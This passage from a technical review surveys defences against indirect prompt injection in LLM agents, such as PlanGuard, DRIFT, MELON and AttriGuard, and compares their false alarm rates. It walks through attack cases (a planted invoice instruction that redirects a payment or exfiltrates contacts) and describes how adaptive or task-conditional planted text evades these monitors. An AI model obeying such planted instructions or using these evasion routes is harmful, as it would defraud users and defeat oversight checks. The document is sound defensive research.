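where X is the set of tools that the model named or called and R is the required set. The score is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. If a task requires no tools, the score is 1 when the model names or calls none and 0 otherwise. The average on those tasks is therefore simply the share in which the model left the tools alone. The table gives averages for some of the models, in percent.

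| Model | Tools required: score for naming | Tools required: score for calling | No tools required: named none | No tools required: called none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 98.7 | 57.3 | 8.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 97.7 | 97.2 | 24.6 | 18.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 98.9 | 92.6 | 29.2 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 98.4 | 96.2 | 44.7 | 14.5 |
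| GPT-5 | 96.6 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.0 | 93.9 | 68.1 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.7 | 84.1 | 14.1 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.3 | 93.8 | 33.2 | 16.3 |

On tasks that required tools, all these models named the tools they needed almost perfectly, but some then failed to call them. Reasoning before acting reduced the gap between naming and calling from 41 points to less than 1 for Qwen3-235B, and from 6 to 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, still had a gap of 43 points. Newer models had smaller gaps. The gap was 15 points for GPT-5 and 4 for GPT-5.5, and it shrank similarly from DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Flash.

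The results in the last two columns are worse. GPT-5.5 classified 68.1% of the tasks that required no tool as needing none, but it refrained from calling one in only 32.7%. It therefore called a tool in at least 35% of these tasks despite having classified them as needing none in the other test. The minimum for GPT-5 is 36%, so the newer model is no better. If clean runs were generally like this, a check that flagged every unplanned call would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.8. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both called unnecessary tools more often with reasoning than without it, which suggests that part of the improvement from reasoning on the other tasks may just come from calling tools more readily.

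Most of these extra calls are probably harmless, because the agents were doing tasks like translation and summarising. An unplanned payment or email could be harmful. A check limited to tools that send money or data might have a far lower false positive rate, but Li and colleagues did not measure how often clean agents make unplanned calls to those tools.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied why a model fails to act on what it seems to know. Whether a tool is necessary depends on the model, since a strong model can do arithmetic unaided that a weak one cannot. So they had four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answer each question ten times without tools. If a model was right all ten times, they counted the tool as unnecessary for that model. They then offered each model a calculator or a search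 tool and recorded whether it made a call.

Whether the models called a tool did not match whether they needed one in 26.5% to 54.0% of 4,000 arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and in 30.8% to 41.8% of 817 factual questions. The models differed in which error they made more often. Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily in 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and failed to call it when necessary in 3.5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 15.0% and 39.0%. Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the models' internal activations. The activations often indicated that a tool was necessary when the model answered without one, and most of the mismatches arose between recognising the need and acting on it.

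These rates make it less surprising that a planner and a tool caller running on the same model disagree. Saying which tools a task requires and deciding to call one seem to be partly separate abilities, at least in small models. The rates are not false positive rates for a check between modules, because no other module records what a model is capable of.

### Reasoning and the action that follows it

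The most reassuring figure for a security check comes from a toy problem. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. Because the grid is so simple, the experimenters could compare the move with an estimate of what the model believed about its position. They obtained the estimate from its activations and worked out from its choices how much it seemed to value each position. They define the belief-action gap as

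R = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)],

where a is the move the model made, a′ ranges over all possible moves, g(s, a) is the inferred value of the position that move a leads to from state s, and E averages over the states the model might believe it is in. A gap of 0 means that no other move looked better given those beliefs.

The average gap was 0.467 when Okcu and colleagues forced the agent to move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. The estimated beliefs became less precise with reasoning, so the improvement did not come from the agent having a clearer idea of where it was. The gap depends on two layers of estimation and has no natural scale, so it is hard to say whether 0.268 is large.

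A second experiment is easier to interpret. The experimenters took the prompt for one decision and attached reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. They cut the reasoning off at an early, middle or late point and forced the model to choose. When they kept 90% of the reasoning, the model chose the move that went with it in 68.9% of 396 pairs. In control pairs, where the prompt and reasoning pointed to the same move, the model chose that move 98.5% of the time. Inserting a single sentence that said the model's second-favourite move was correct could also change its choice. The model switched to that move every time if it had been fairly unsure, and in 62.5% of cases if it had been at least 95% confident.

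In clean decisions, nearly complete reasoning and the resulting action disagreed only 1.5% of the time. If that rate held for working agents, such a disagreement could be strong evidence of hijacking, with a likelihood ratio of up to about 67. But the same experiment also gives a reason to expect few disagreements in hijacked agents. If the action follows the reasoning text, planted text that changes the reasoning will usually change the action too, although this doesn't establish what hijacked agents actually write.

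The comparison also has to use the end of the reasoning, because checking against an early remark would raise many false alarms. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the text. Even in this simple world, the model was sometimes inconsistent. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway.

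### Harmless causes

Some inconsistency is sampling variation. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and small differences early in a run can lead to different tool calls later. Jha and colleagues ran agents several times on each fault. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found the right cause at least once for 89% of the faults but every time for only 51%. So for 38% of the faults, some runs were right and others wrong, with no attacker involved. In those cases, a second run of the same agent would have been a poor reference for checking the first.

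Different models often disagree about which tools to use. Yang and colleagues looked at optional tools, which some successful models used for a task and others did not. On tasks that both completed, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same decision about only 20% of optional tools, while Kimi-K2 and Claude agreed on 66%. In a small test on 14 tasks, agreement between GPT-5 and Claude rose from 21% to 76% when the scaffold gave explicit instructions about using tools efficiently. An operator therefore can't simply adopt a published false positive rate, because changing the model or prompt may alter it severalfold.

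Tool errors also cause mismatches. When a call fails, the agent repeats it, corrects an argument or tries a different tool, none of which was in the plan. Jha and colleagues found that about 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's tool calls repeated earlier ones, and that the vast majority of these repeats were retries of failed calls. Agents also cause errors by acting too soon. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), a study of 900 runs, lists premature action as a recurring pattern, for example when an agent guesses how a database is organised instead of looking. The corrected call then differs from the one the agent announced. These mismatches should be fairly easy to excuse, since the error message appears in the trajectory just before the change.

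Forgotten context is harder to recognise because nothing in the record shows when the agent forgets. During a long run, the agent may lose track of a step it planned or a fact it has already read. Such mismatches probably become more common as runs get longer, so an operator who measures the false alarm rate on short tasks could underestimate it for long ones.

Replanning after new information is the most troublesome cause of inconsistency for security. If the invoice says that Alder has moved its billing to an online portal, the agent has to visit the portal, a step that no plan written beforehand will include. A check that accepted any change resulting from something the agent had just read would avoid this false alarm, but it would also let through indirect prompt injection, which works through what the agent reads.

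## Experiments comparing an agent's actions with a plan made in advance

An isolated planner, which receives only the user's request and the list of tools, can provide a clean reference for detecting attacks that arrive through retrieved content. After the planner writes its plan, the agent works as usual, and a separate program compares each tool call with the plan before the scaffold runs it. It is hard to decide what to do when a call doesn't match, because agents that haven't been hijacked also depart from plans.

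### PlanGuard's three rules

PlanGuard, which Gong and Deng published in April 2026, is a simple version of this design. Its planner produces a set of permitted actions, and PlanGuard applies three rules to each call that the agent proposes:

1. If the tool and its arguments exactly match a permitted action, the call goes ahead.
2. If the tool is not in the set, PlanGuard blocks the call.
3. If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's intent.

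The third rule exists because a model often writes the same argument differently from one run to the next. In Gong and Deng's example, the planner writes a date as "last_week" and the agent writes "lastweek". The judge receives the user's request, the permitted set, the proposed call and the reasoning the agent wrote before proposing it.

For the Alder request, the planner might permit a file search, a file read, a payment and a memory entry. In outcome A, the agent tries to email the user's contact list to the attacker. The email tool isn't permitted, so PlanGuard blocks the call without consulting the judge. If the user had also asked the agent to email Alder a receipt, the tool would be permitted and the call would go to the judge. The judge could still reject the call because it sends a contact list instead of a receipt, but the defence would then depend on a model judging the call correctly.

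In outcome B, the agent pays the right amount to the attacker's account. The planner permitted a payment but had no access to the account number, so the call's arguments differ from the plan and the call goes to the judge. The judge receives a request to pay Alder's invoice, a payment to some account, and probably a line of reasoning that attributes the number to the invoice. It would receive the same input for an honest payment. It can therefore only approve both or block both, so its verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

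Gong and Deng acknowledge this gap, giving "Pay the bill in the email" as an example, and plan to extract such values with fixed rules. Those rules could stop a planted instruction from changing the account number between the invoice and the payment, but they would not help if the attacker had changed the number on the invoice itself. PlanGuard has a real chance of catching outcome B only if the user's request includes Alder's account number, because the planner can then copy it into the plan.

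### What the PlanGuard test measured

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for both the agent and PlanGuard's components. To avoid crediting PlanGuard with attacks that the model's safety training had stopped, they told the agent, "If the tool's return contains a command, you MUST execute it." Without PlanGuard, the agent carried out 56.90% of the attacks that do direct harm and 88.67% of those that steal data. The paper's overall attack success rate of 72.8% is the unweighted average of the two. With PlanGuard, the rate was 0% for both types of attack.

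Exact matching without the judge also gave 0%, but it flagged 27.00% of harmless cases in the direct-harm subset and 38.01% in the data-theft subset. Adding the judge reduced these false positive rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

The paper's headline false positive rate of 1.49% is hard to reconcile with the separate rates for the two subsets, which have a plain average of 2.13%. A weighted average would be 1.49% only if the direct-harm subset had more than three times as many harmless cases as the data-theft subset. Gong and Deng don't give the numbers of cases, and they describe the harmless ones only as "benign scenarios". Every case in InjecAgent contains an attack, and both subsets use the same 17 user requests, so simply removing the attacks would leave the same tasks in both subsets. The separate rates are safer to use than the 1.49%.

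A larger problem is that the experiment tests whether the judge accepts harmless changes to arguments, but not whether it rejects malicious ones. InjecAgent's attacks always use an unplanned tool, so the second rule is enough to block them all, and none had to reach the judge. This is why exact matching alone achieved a 0% attack success rate. A judge that approved every call it saw would have achieved the same rate, with even fewer false alarms. The experiment is good evidence that PlanGuard stops outcome A, but it provides no evidence about outcome B, even for requests that do include the account number.

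For outcome A, the full system has a likelihood ratio of about 100 in one subset and 30 in the other, compared with at most 3.7 and 2.6 for exact matching alone. If attackers hijacked 1 run in 1,000, about 9% of the full system's alarms would be real in the first subset and about 3% in the second.

Longer tasks would probably produce more false alarms. The judge never reviews calls to unlisted tools, so harmless calls to such tools can have occurred in at most 0.97% and 3.28% of the harmless cases. These rates are much lower than the rates of unnecessary tool use in *From Knowing to Acting*. The difference may be because InjecAgent's format supplies the first step, which leaves the agent little opportunity to depart from the plan.

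Another weakness is that the judge reads the agent's reasoning, which planted text can influence, for example by supplying a plausible excuse for a new payee. Gong and Deng criticise an earlier defence on similar grounds, arguing that if planted text has taken over a model, it has probably manipulated the model's reasoning as well. They expect format checks on dates, identifiers and currencies to reject any message to the judge that an attacker hides in a tool's arguments, but the body of an email and the agent's reasoning have no such format to check. Testing the judge with and without the reasoning, on attacks that change only arguments, would show whether including it does more good than harm.

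### Less literal comparisons

Other systems also start from the user's request but allow more variation. They include IPIGuard (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), DRIFT (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Task Shield (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) and Meta's AlignmentCheck, one of the security tools that *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes.

| System | Reference | Treatment of a call that doesn't match |
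|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard | A set of permitted tool calls | Blocks unlisted tools; a model judges changed arguments |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned calls, with blanks for unknown arguments | Allows additional calls that only read data |
| DRIFT | A sequence of tools, with a checklist for each tool's arguments | Allows calls that only read data; a model judges the rest and can add them to the plan |
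| Task Shield | A list of tasks extracted from the user's messages | A model scores whether the call contributes to any of the tasks |
| AlignmentCheck | The user's stated objective | A model reviews the whole trajectory and looks for drift |

IPIGuard is closer to prevention than detection, because the agent can only carry out its plan. It is useful here because it explicitly handles missing arguments. For the Alder task, the planner would list a file read and a payment, mark the account and amount as unknown, and record that the payment depends on the file. Once the agent has read the invoice, a model fills in the account and amount.

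Planted text could tell that model to fill in the attacker's account. IPIGuard therefore prompts the model to put any instruction it finds in the data into a separate tool call. The system never runs this call but returns a fake success result. The model can then treat the instruction as dealt with and fill in the original payment correctly.

An and colleagues tested these parts separately on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini and an attack that presents the attacker's instruction as an important message. Without a defence, 27.19% of attacks succeeded. A fixed graph alone reduced the rate to 3.18%. The graph prevented unplanned calls, so the attacks that still succeeded must have worked through planned ones, as in outcome B. Adding the fake calls reduced the rate to 0.32%.

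This provides some evidence about changed arguments, which InjecAgent could not. But the technique works only if the planted text reads as an instruction, so it cannot help when a fraudster replaces the digits on the invoice.

DRIFT's argument checklist has a similar limit. It records what each argument should contain and which earlier result it depends on, so it could require the account number to come from the invoice. That would catch a number taken from an unrelated email, but not a false number on the invoice itself.

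In An and colleagues' test without fake calls, allowing additional reads raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 52.58% to 64.95%, but it also raised attack success from 3.18% to 4.77%. They attribute the rise in attack success to harmless behaviour that the benchmark counts as an attack, such as visiting a website that the attacker names. DRIFT also lets calls through if they only read data. This is not always safe, since a web address can carry stolen data to the server that receives the request. A check that exempts reading should probably still examine requests to outside websites.

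### The price of keeping to the plan

DRIFT gives the clearest measurement of how much enforcing a fixed plan reduces an agent's usefulness. Li and colleagues added the parts of the defence one at a time to a GPT-4o-mini agent on AgentDojo. Compared with no defence, a fixed plan cut the attack success rate from 30.67% to 2.14%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 63.55% to 43.22%.

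They then let a model approve departures from the plan that fit the user's request. The agent completed 58.48% of harmless tasks, recovering about three quarters of the loss, but attack success rose to 5.41%. Adding a filter that removes conflicting instructions from tool results lowered attack success to 1.35%, with 57.29% of harmless tasks completed. This system does more than compare actions with a plan, and some of its security comes from detecting exposure. The filter alone reduced attack success to 8.96%.

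These figures give a rough idea of the false positive rate, though they don't measure it directly. If blocked calls caused the 20-point loss under the fixed plan, the check interfered with at least 20% of harmless runs, so any departure from the plan had a likelihood ratio of at most 5. Li and colleagues found that success under the fixed plan fell sharply once tasks needed three or more steps. A longer task gives the agent more chances to learn something the planner did not anticipate.

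Task Shield checks an agent's actions against the user's tasks rather than a fixed sequence of steps. A language model extracts a list of tasks from the user's messages and scores how much each later instruction or tool call contributes to each task, from 0 to 1. Task Shield flags an instruction or call only if its total score is 0. It then sends the agent an explanation of the problem and a reminder of the user's goals, so a false alarm need not end the task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the important-message attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. The agent also completed 73.20% of harmless tasks, compared with 69.07% without Task Shield.

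The generous threshold helps explain why Task Shield is so tolerant, but it also limits what the system can detect. In outcome B, the payment to the attacker appears to contribute to "pay the March invoice" and would probably score well above 0. Jia and colleagues describe an agent that emails Bob although the user asked it to email Alice. Task Shield can recognise that mistake because Alice's name is in the request. Jia and colleagues also warn that Task Shield's reliance on a language model leaves it vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it, and they tested it on only one benchmark and one family of models.

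The attacks that still succeed against these systems are concentrated in AgentDojo's banking setting. Jia and colleagues' percentages imply that 13 of 629 attacks succeeded against Task Shield with GPT-4o, nine of them among the 144 banking cases. For IPIGuard, 10 of the 16 successes across four kinds of attack were in banking. With DRIFT, 4.86% of banking attacks succeeded, compared with 0.54% of office attacks and none in the other two settings. The user and the attacker are most likely to need the same payment tool in banking, so this pattern is consistent with changed arguments being the main weakness. The totals alone do not prove it, since the settings differ in other ways.

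Attacks that stay close to the user's task may also be harder for the agent itself to resist. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated attacks that keep most of a correct answer but change a detail, such as the starting time in an announcement, or add something harmful. They counted a success if any of up to three attacks on a task worked. All seven models they tested were more vulnerable to these attacks than to a standard set with fixed goals. On language tasks, the standard attacks succeeded in 3.2% of cases against a model trained specifically to resist planted instructions, while the attacks aimed at an incorrect answer succeeded in 36.7%. They tested models rather than plan checks, but the result suggests that InjecAgent's focus on unplanned tools is a more serious limitation, because the attacks it leaves out may succeed more often and are also the hardest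 to detect by comparing actions with a plan.

AlignmentCheck has the loosest reference, the user's stated objective rather than a plan. A language model checks the agent's reasoning and actions for contradictions or a change of goal. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news report on the release, says that it detected 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 33. The false positive rates in Abbasi and colleagues' independent tests imply a ratio of at most 25 in the best case and about 3 in the worst. Chennabasappa and colleagues themselves called AlignmentCheck "still experimental".

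Reading the whole trajectory should help the model notice a gradual change of direction that no single call would reveal. But it also exposes the model to the planted text and to reasoning influenced by that text, which could distort its comparison of the agent's behaviour with the objective, even though the objective itself is clean.

### Lists that are fixed too early

A list of tool names is an even simpler reference. AgentDojo includes a defence called the tool filter, in which a language model predicts from the user's request which tools the agent will need and removes the rest. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the tool filter with their own defence. The table gives the percentage of harmless AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed.

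| Model | No defence | Tool filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.41 | 65.98 |
| o3-mini | 57.73 | 4.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.88 | 4.12 |

With the tool filter, o3-mini completed just 4 of the 97 tasks. No attack succeeded against o3-mini or the Llama agent, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing nearly all the tools.

The size of the loss depends on more than whether the list of tools is fixed in advance. Jia and colleagues found that the tool filter increased the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.07% to 72.16%. In *From Knowing to Acting*, most models could almost perfectly name the tools that a task needed, so it would be surprising if o3-mini and Llama could not identify them at all. The filter's prompt, or the way it parses the answer, may be partly responsible. An operator would need to test a filter with the model that will use it.

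### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

Even a perfect planner cannot list steps that depend on information it doesn't have. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sort user requests into three kinds, which determine how much of a plan the planner can write in advance:

| Request | What the planner knows | Example from AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | The action and its arguments | Change my address to the one given here |
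| Arguments left open | The action, but not all its arguments | Pay the bill in a named file |
| Action left open | Only where to look for the action | Do all the tasks on my to-do list at a web address |

For a fully specified request, comparing the agent's actions with the plan can reveal both an unplanned tool and a changed argument. The Alder request leaves the arguments open, so the comparison can reveal an unplanned tool but not a wrong account. With the to-do list, the plan contains little except the instruction to read the list. A check then has to either block the tasks on the list or allow them regardless of who wrote them. An attacker who can add a line to the list is giving the agent the kind of instruction the user told it to follow.

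An and colleagues argue that users should avoid such requests because they invite attacks. Their system therefore refuses to add calls that change anything, and they report that it fails some tasks in the office setting as a result. The advice is sensible, but many people want an agent so that they don't have to spell out each step.

Ma and colleagues tested DRIFT and Progent, a system that updates the agent's tool permissions as it works. With these defences, at most 11% of attacks succeeded on any of the three kinds of request. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini carried out 87.5% of a standard set of attacks on requests that left the action open. Ma and colleagues explain that for many of these requests, the two systems permit only tools that read data, so neither an attacker nor the user can make the agent change anything. DRIFT reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by 18 percentage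 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent reduced it by at most 7.

AgentDojo probably understates this drawback. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan after reading something. All 60 tasks in the benchmark they built require this. Their tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and each includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, in percent.

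| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33 | 37.80 |
| DRIFT | 30.00 | 0.83 |
| Tool filter | 8.33 | 4.22 |
| Progent | 6.67 | 1.69 |
| CaMeL, which fixes the agent's actions in advance | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Progent lost most of its usefulness here, although it had lost little on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of tools, which made it harder to assign the right permissions, and to errors that accumulated over longer tasks. DRIFT did best because it can revise its plan, but it still lost over 40% of the tasks that the undefended agent could complete.

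Some of this loss may occur because no user was available during the tests. When DRIFT's judge rejects a departure from the plan, the system is meant to ask the user for approval, but its developers count this as a refusal in their tests. The AgentDyn experimenters also told agents to finish without asking for confirmation. DRIFT could complete more of these tasks if someone were available to approve a login or a newly discovered payment. For a payment to an unfamiliar account, the question would help most if it showed the account number beside the one from February, since a user who sees only "Pay Alder's March invoice?" will probably say yes.

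## Experiments that run the agent again with part of its input removed

A plan written in advance can't include steps that depend on what the agent reads. Another way to get a reference is to let the agent read everything, run it a second time with part of its input changed, and compare the two runs. This method rests on an idea about what drives a hijacked action. If planted text has taken over the agent, its next tool call depends on that text and hardly at all on the user's request:

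P(A | U, O) ≈ P(A | O),

where A is the next action, U is the user's request and O is everything the agent's tools have returned so far. In a harmless run, taking away U should make the action much less likely.

In outcome A of the Alder example, for instance, if an experimenter deletes the request to pay the invoice but leaves the planted line about the contact list, the agent will probably still email the list, but it will have no reason to look for Alder's March invoice. An experimenter can instead weaken or remove the outside text, O, and check whether the action disappears.

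### Hiding the user's request

MELON, a defence that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, queries the same model again each time the agent proposes a tool call, but without the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. In this masked run, the model receives all the tool results so far, combined into one text. The request is replaced with a neutral prompt to summarise the text and carry out any instructions in it.

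If the invoice contains only a bill, the agent should produce a summary and make no tool calls in the masked run. If the invoice contains the planted line, the agent will probably send the email in the masked run, and a hijacked agent will propose the same email in the original run. MELON therefore raises an alarm when the same tool call appears in both runs, whereas a check like PlanGuard's treats a mismatch as the warning sign. Almost everything in the masked run is text that an attacker could have written, so the run shows what the agent would do if it simply obeyed that text and can't serve as a clean reference.

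When Zhu and colleagues deleted the request without replacing it, the model sometimes treated the earlier tool results as examples and made arbitrary calls in the same style. MELON therefore replaces the request with a neutral prompt, which gives the model something else to do. A hijacked agent may also finish paying Alder before it turns to the attacker's task, whereas the masked run, which lacks the request to pay Alder, starts on the attacker's task immediately. To allow for this difference in timing, MELON stores every call from the masked run in a cache and compares each new call in the original run with all of them.

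To compare two calls, MELON writes each one as a short text and uses an embedding model, which represents a text as a vector (a list of numbers). The similarity of a call c from the original run and a cached call h is

sim(c, h) = φ(c)·φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|),

where φ is the embedding. A similarity above 0.8 for any pair raises the alarm and ends the run. For payments, MELON compares only the recipient and the amount, and for emails only the recipients, because a model may word the same message differently each time. The exact threshold hardly matters on AgentDojo. With thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, between 0.95% and 1.11% of attacks succeeded. Restricting the comparison to tool calls matters much more. When Zhu and colleagues also compared the text around the calls, 17.33% of attacks succeeded.

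MELON lets an agent continue if it reads planted text but ignores it. A tool call in the masked run shows only that the outside text contains an instruction, so MELON doesn't flag the agent as compromised unless the original run makes a similar call.

### How well MELON worked

The main results are early and come from models that are now old. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced the attack success rate, averaged over four ways of wording the attack, from 16.06% to 0.24%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 80.41% to 68.04%. With a version that repeated the user's request after every tool result, the agent completed 76.29% of harmless tasks, and the attack success rate was 0.32%. Each masked run requires another call to the model, so MELON roughly doubles the cost of running the agent.

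MELON raised false alarms on 9 of 97 harmless tasks, or 9.28%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore at most about 11, and if attackers hijacked 1 run in 1,000, only about 1% of alarms would come from hijacked runs. Zhu and colleagues argue that the nine false alarms are not really mistakes, because all nine tasks told the agent to fetch outside instructions, such as a to-do list at a web address, and follow them without checking them.

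One of their own examples, the Alder task, doesn't fit that description very well. The user asks the agent to pay a bill in a named file, and the bill asks the reader to pay by bank transfer to a given account. The masked run makes the payment because the bill requests it, and the original run makes the same payment, so MELON flags it. Many real invoices contain a similar request, so an agent that pays bills could have a much higher false positive rate than 9.28%.

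In this example, whether MELON raises an alarm for outcome B depends on the wording of the invoice, not on who owns the account. If the invoice asks for payment to a stated account, MELON will probably raise an alarm whether the account belongs to Alder or to a fraudster. If the invoice only lists an account number, the masked run has no instruction to follow, so MELON will probably raise no alarm in either case. MELON does better if an attacker adds a separate instruction to an invoice that contains no others, since only the altered invoice would then produce a matching call.

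Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In 72.73% of them, the attack worked through the agent's text alone, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. Outcome C belongs to this group, and no comparison of tool calls could catch it. In another 15.15%, the agent already had some of the information the attacker wanted in the original run, so it skipped calls that it made in the masked run. In the remaining cases, the agent invented either the information or a tool.

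Later tests of MELON were less favourable. *AttriGuard* reports that with Llama-3.3-70B, MELON reduced average attack success only from 15.48% to 10.46%. Zhu and colleagues had reported a fall from 28.50% to 1.27% with the same model. The two teams used different attacks and tasks, which may explain part of the gap. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AttriGuard team found that MELON worked about as well as in the original tests, letting through 0.26% of attacks. Kim and colleagues found that MELON reduced the share of harmless tasks Claude Sonnet 4 completed from 89.44% to 74.29%. Without any defence, that model carried out only 2.32% of a standard set of attacks.

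Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem. AttriGuard tested defences against an automated attacker that knew how each one worked, saw which calls it blocked, and could try up to 200 versions of the planted text per case. On a sample of 61 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the fixed attacks got past MELON, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 82.0% of the cases, and in 90.2% with 500 tries. An attacker could plausibly evade MELON by making the planted instruction conditional on the user's task. If the instruction is "If you are paying a bill, first do this", the agent has no reason to follow it in the masked run, where it has no bill to pay.

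### The error bound

Zhu and colleagues call MELON "provable" because of a mathematical bound on its errors. The bound applies to an extended version that uses n different neutral prompts and averages the similarity scores. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For a harmless action,

P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ_B)²),

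where θ is the alarm threshold and μ_B is the expected similarity between the two runs when the action is harmless. The bound on missed attacks has the same form, with μ_V − θ in place of θ − μ_B, where μ_V is the expected similarity in a successful attack.

In the paper's example, μ_B is 0.3, μ_V is 0.7, θ is 0.5 and there are 100 prompts. The formula then gives

exp(−2 × 100 × 0.2²) = exp(−8) ≈ 0.00034,

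or about 3.4 errors in 10,000. The paper prints 1.8 in 10,000, which appears to be an arithmetical slip.

The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. All 100 prompts would go to the same model with the same tool results, so if one masked run makes a mistake, the others will often make it too. If their errors were identical, 100 prompts would be no better than one, and the bound would be exp(−0.08), or about 92%. Even with the moderate correlation that Kohli measured between different models, 100 detectors would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones. Putting 2.5 into the formula gives a bound of about 82%, though this is only a rough illustration because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't formally allow the substitution.

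The bound also assumes that harmless actions have an expected similarity below the threshold, which is false for the bill. Every neutral prompt that tells the model to follow instructions may produce the same payment, so using more prompts would make the false alarm more certain. Zhu and colleagues tested five neutral prompts separately and found similar overall results, but this doesn't show whether the prompts fail on different cases.

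### Weakening the tool results

AttriGuard keeps the user's request and changes the outside text. Its developers reason that tool results in an honest task mostly supply facts, such as an amount or an address, while the user's request supplies the reason to act. Planted text has to supply a reason as well. They define the control effect of the tool results on a call c as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c),

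where p(c) is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the tool results as they are, and p₀(c) is the probability if the same results still supplied their facts but could not steer the agent. If planted text raises the probability of an email from 0.009 to 0.9, the control effect is log 100, or about 4.6. Commercial models often don't reveal such probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a simpler test. It runs the agent again on a weakened version of the tool results and checks whether the call survives.

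A language model produces the weakened version by rewriting the text in up to three ways:

1. It turns structured data that resembles a tool call into ordinary sentences.
2. It turns commands into descriptions. An order to send a report, for example, becomes a remark that the text calls for sending one.
3. It weakens claims that an action is necessary. If the text insists that the agent can't finish without paying someone, the new version merely mentions a claim that the payment has some bearing on the task.

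The second run keeps the agent's actual earlier actions so small differences between the runs don't accumulate. If the second run doesn't use the proposed tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If it makes an identical call, the call goes ahead. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. Unlike PlanGuard's judge, this one doesn't read the agent's reasoning, which planted text may have influenced. A blocked call returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent can continue with the user's task.

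In principle, this design avoids MELON's false alarm on the bill. The rewritten bill still contains the account number and the user's request still asks for payment, so the second run should make the same payment. But if an attacker has replaced the account number with their own, the second run will probably pay the attacker too, leaving the judge no difference to catch. If the attacker instead leaves Alder's number alone and adds an instruction to use another account, the rewriting may weaken that instruction enough for the second run to pay Alder, and the judge could then catch the difference.

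With the first two kinds of rewriting, AttriGuard stopped every attack in the team's main comparison with other defences. The comparison tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B on AgentDojo with four fixed styles of attack. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 16.89% with Gemini and 15.48% with Llama. With AttriGuard, the share of harmless tasks completed rose from 57.61% to 67.39% with Gemini and fell from 59.78% to 54.35% with Llama. These rates don't show how many harmless calls AttriGuard blocked, because an agent can often recover from a block. The average run took about three times as long.

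The perfect score excludes 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases, which the developers removed because the attack worked only through text or because the user had handed the decision over to outside content. The test therefore does not cover outcome C or the to-do list. The amount of rewriting also matters. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, 12.17% of attacks succeeded when AttriGuard rewrote only structured data, and none did when it also rewrote commands.

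The adaptive attacker succeeded against AttriGuard in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, much less often than against MELON. The same team designed the defence and the attacker, and used a stricter setting of AttriGuard than in its main tests, so independent tests would be valuable. Every successful attack aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker could do this by mildly hinting that the site had more information, and reading another page is a plausible part of many tasks. As with outcome B, an attacker doesn't need to give orders when the harmful action already seems to serve the user's request.

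### Removing one piece at a time

CausalArmor, the defence that Kim and colleagues developed, measures how much each piece of the input supports an action. It does this only for privileged actions, such as sending money or messages. For a piece of input X and a proposed action Y, the leave-one-out score is

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X),

where C is the whole input. CausalArmor calculates the score for the user's request and for each tool result, and divides it by the length of the action. By default, it flags any tool result with a higher score than the request. A threshold τ can make the test stricter or looser.

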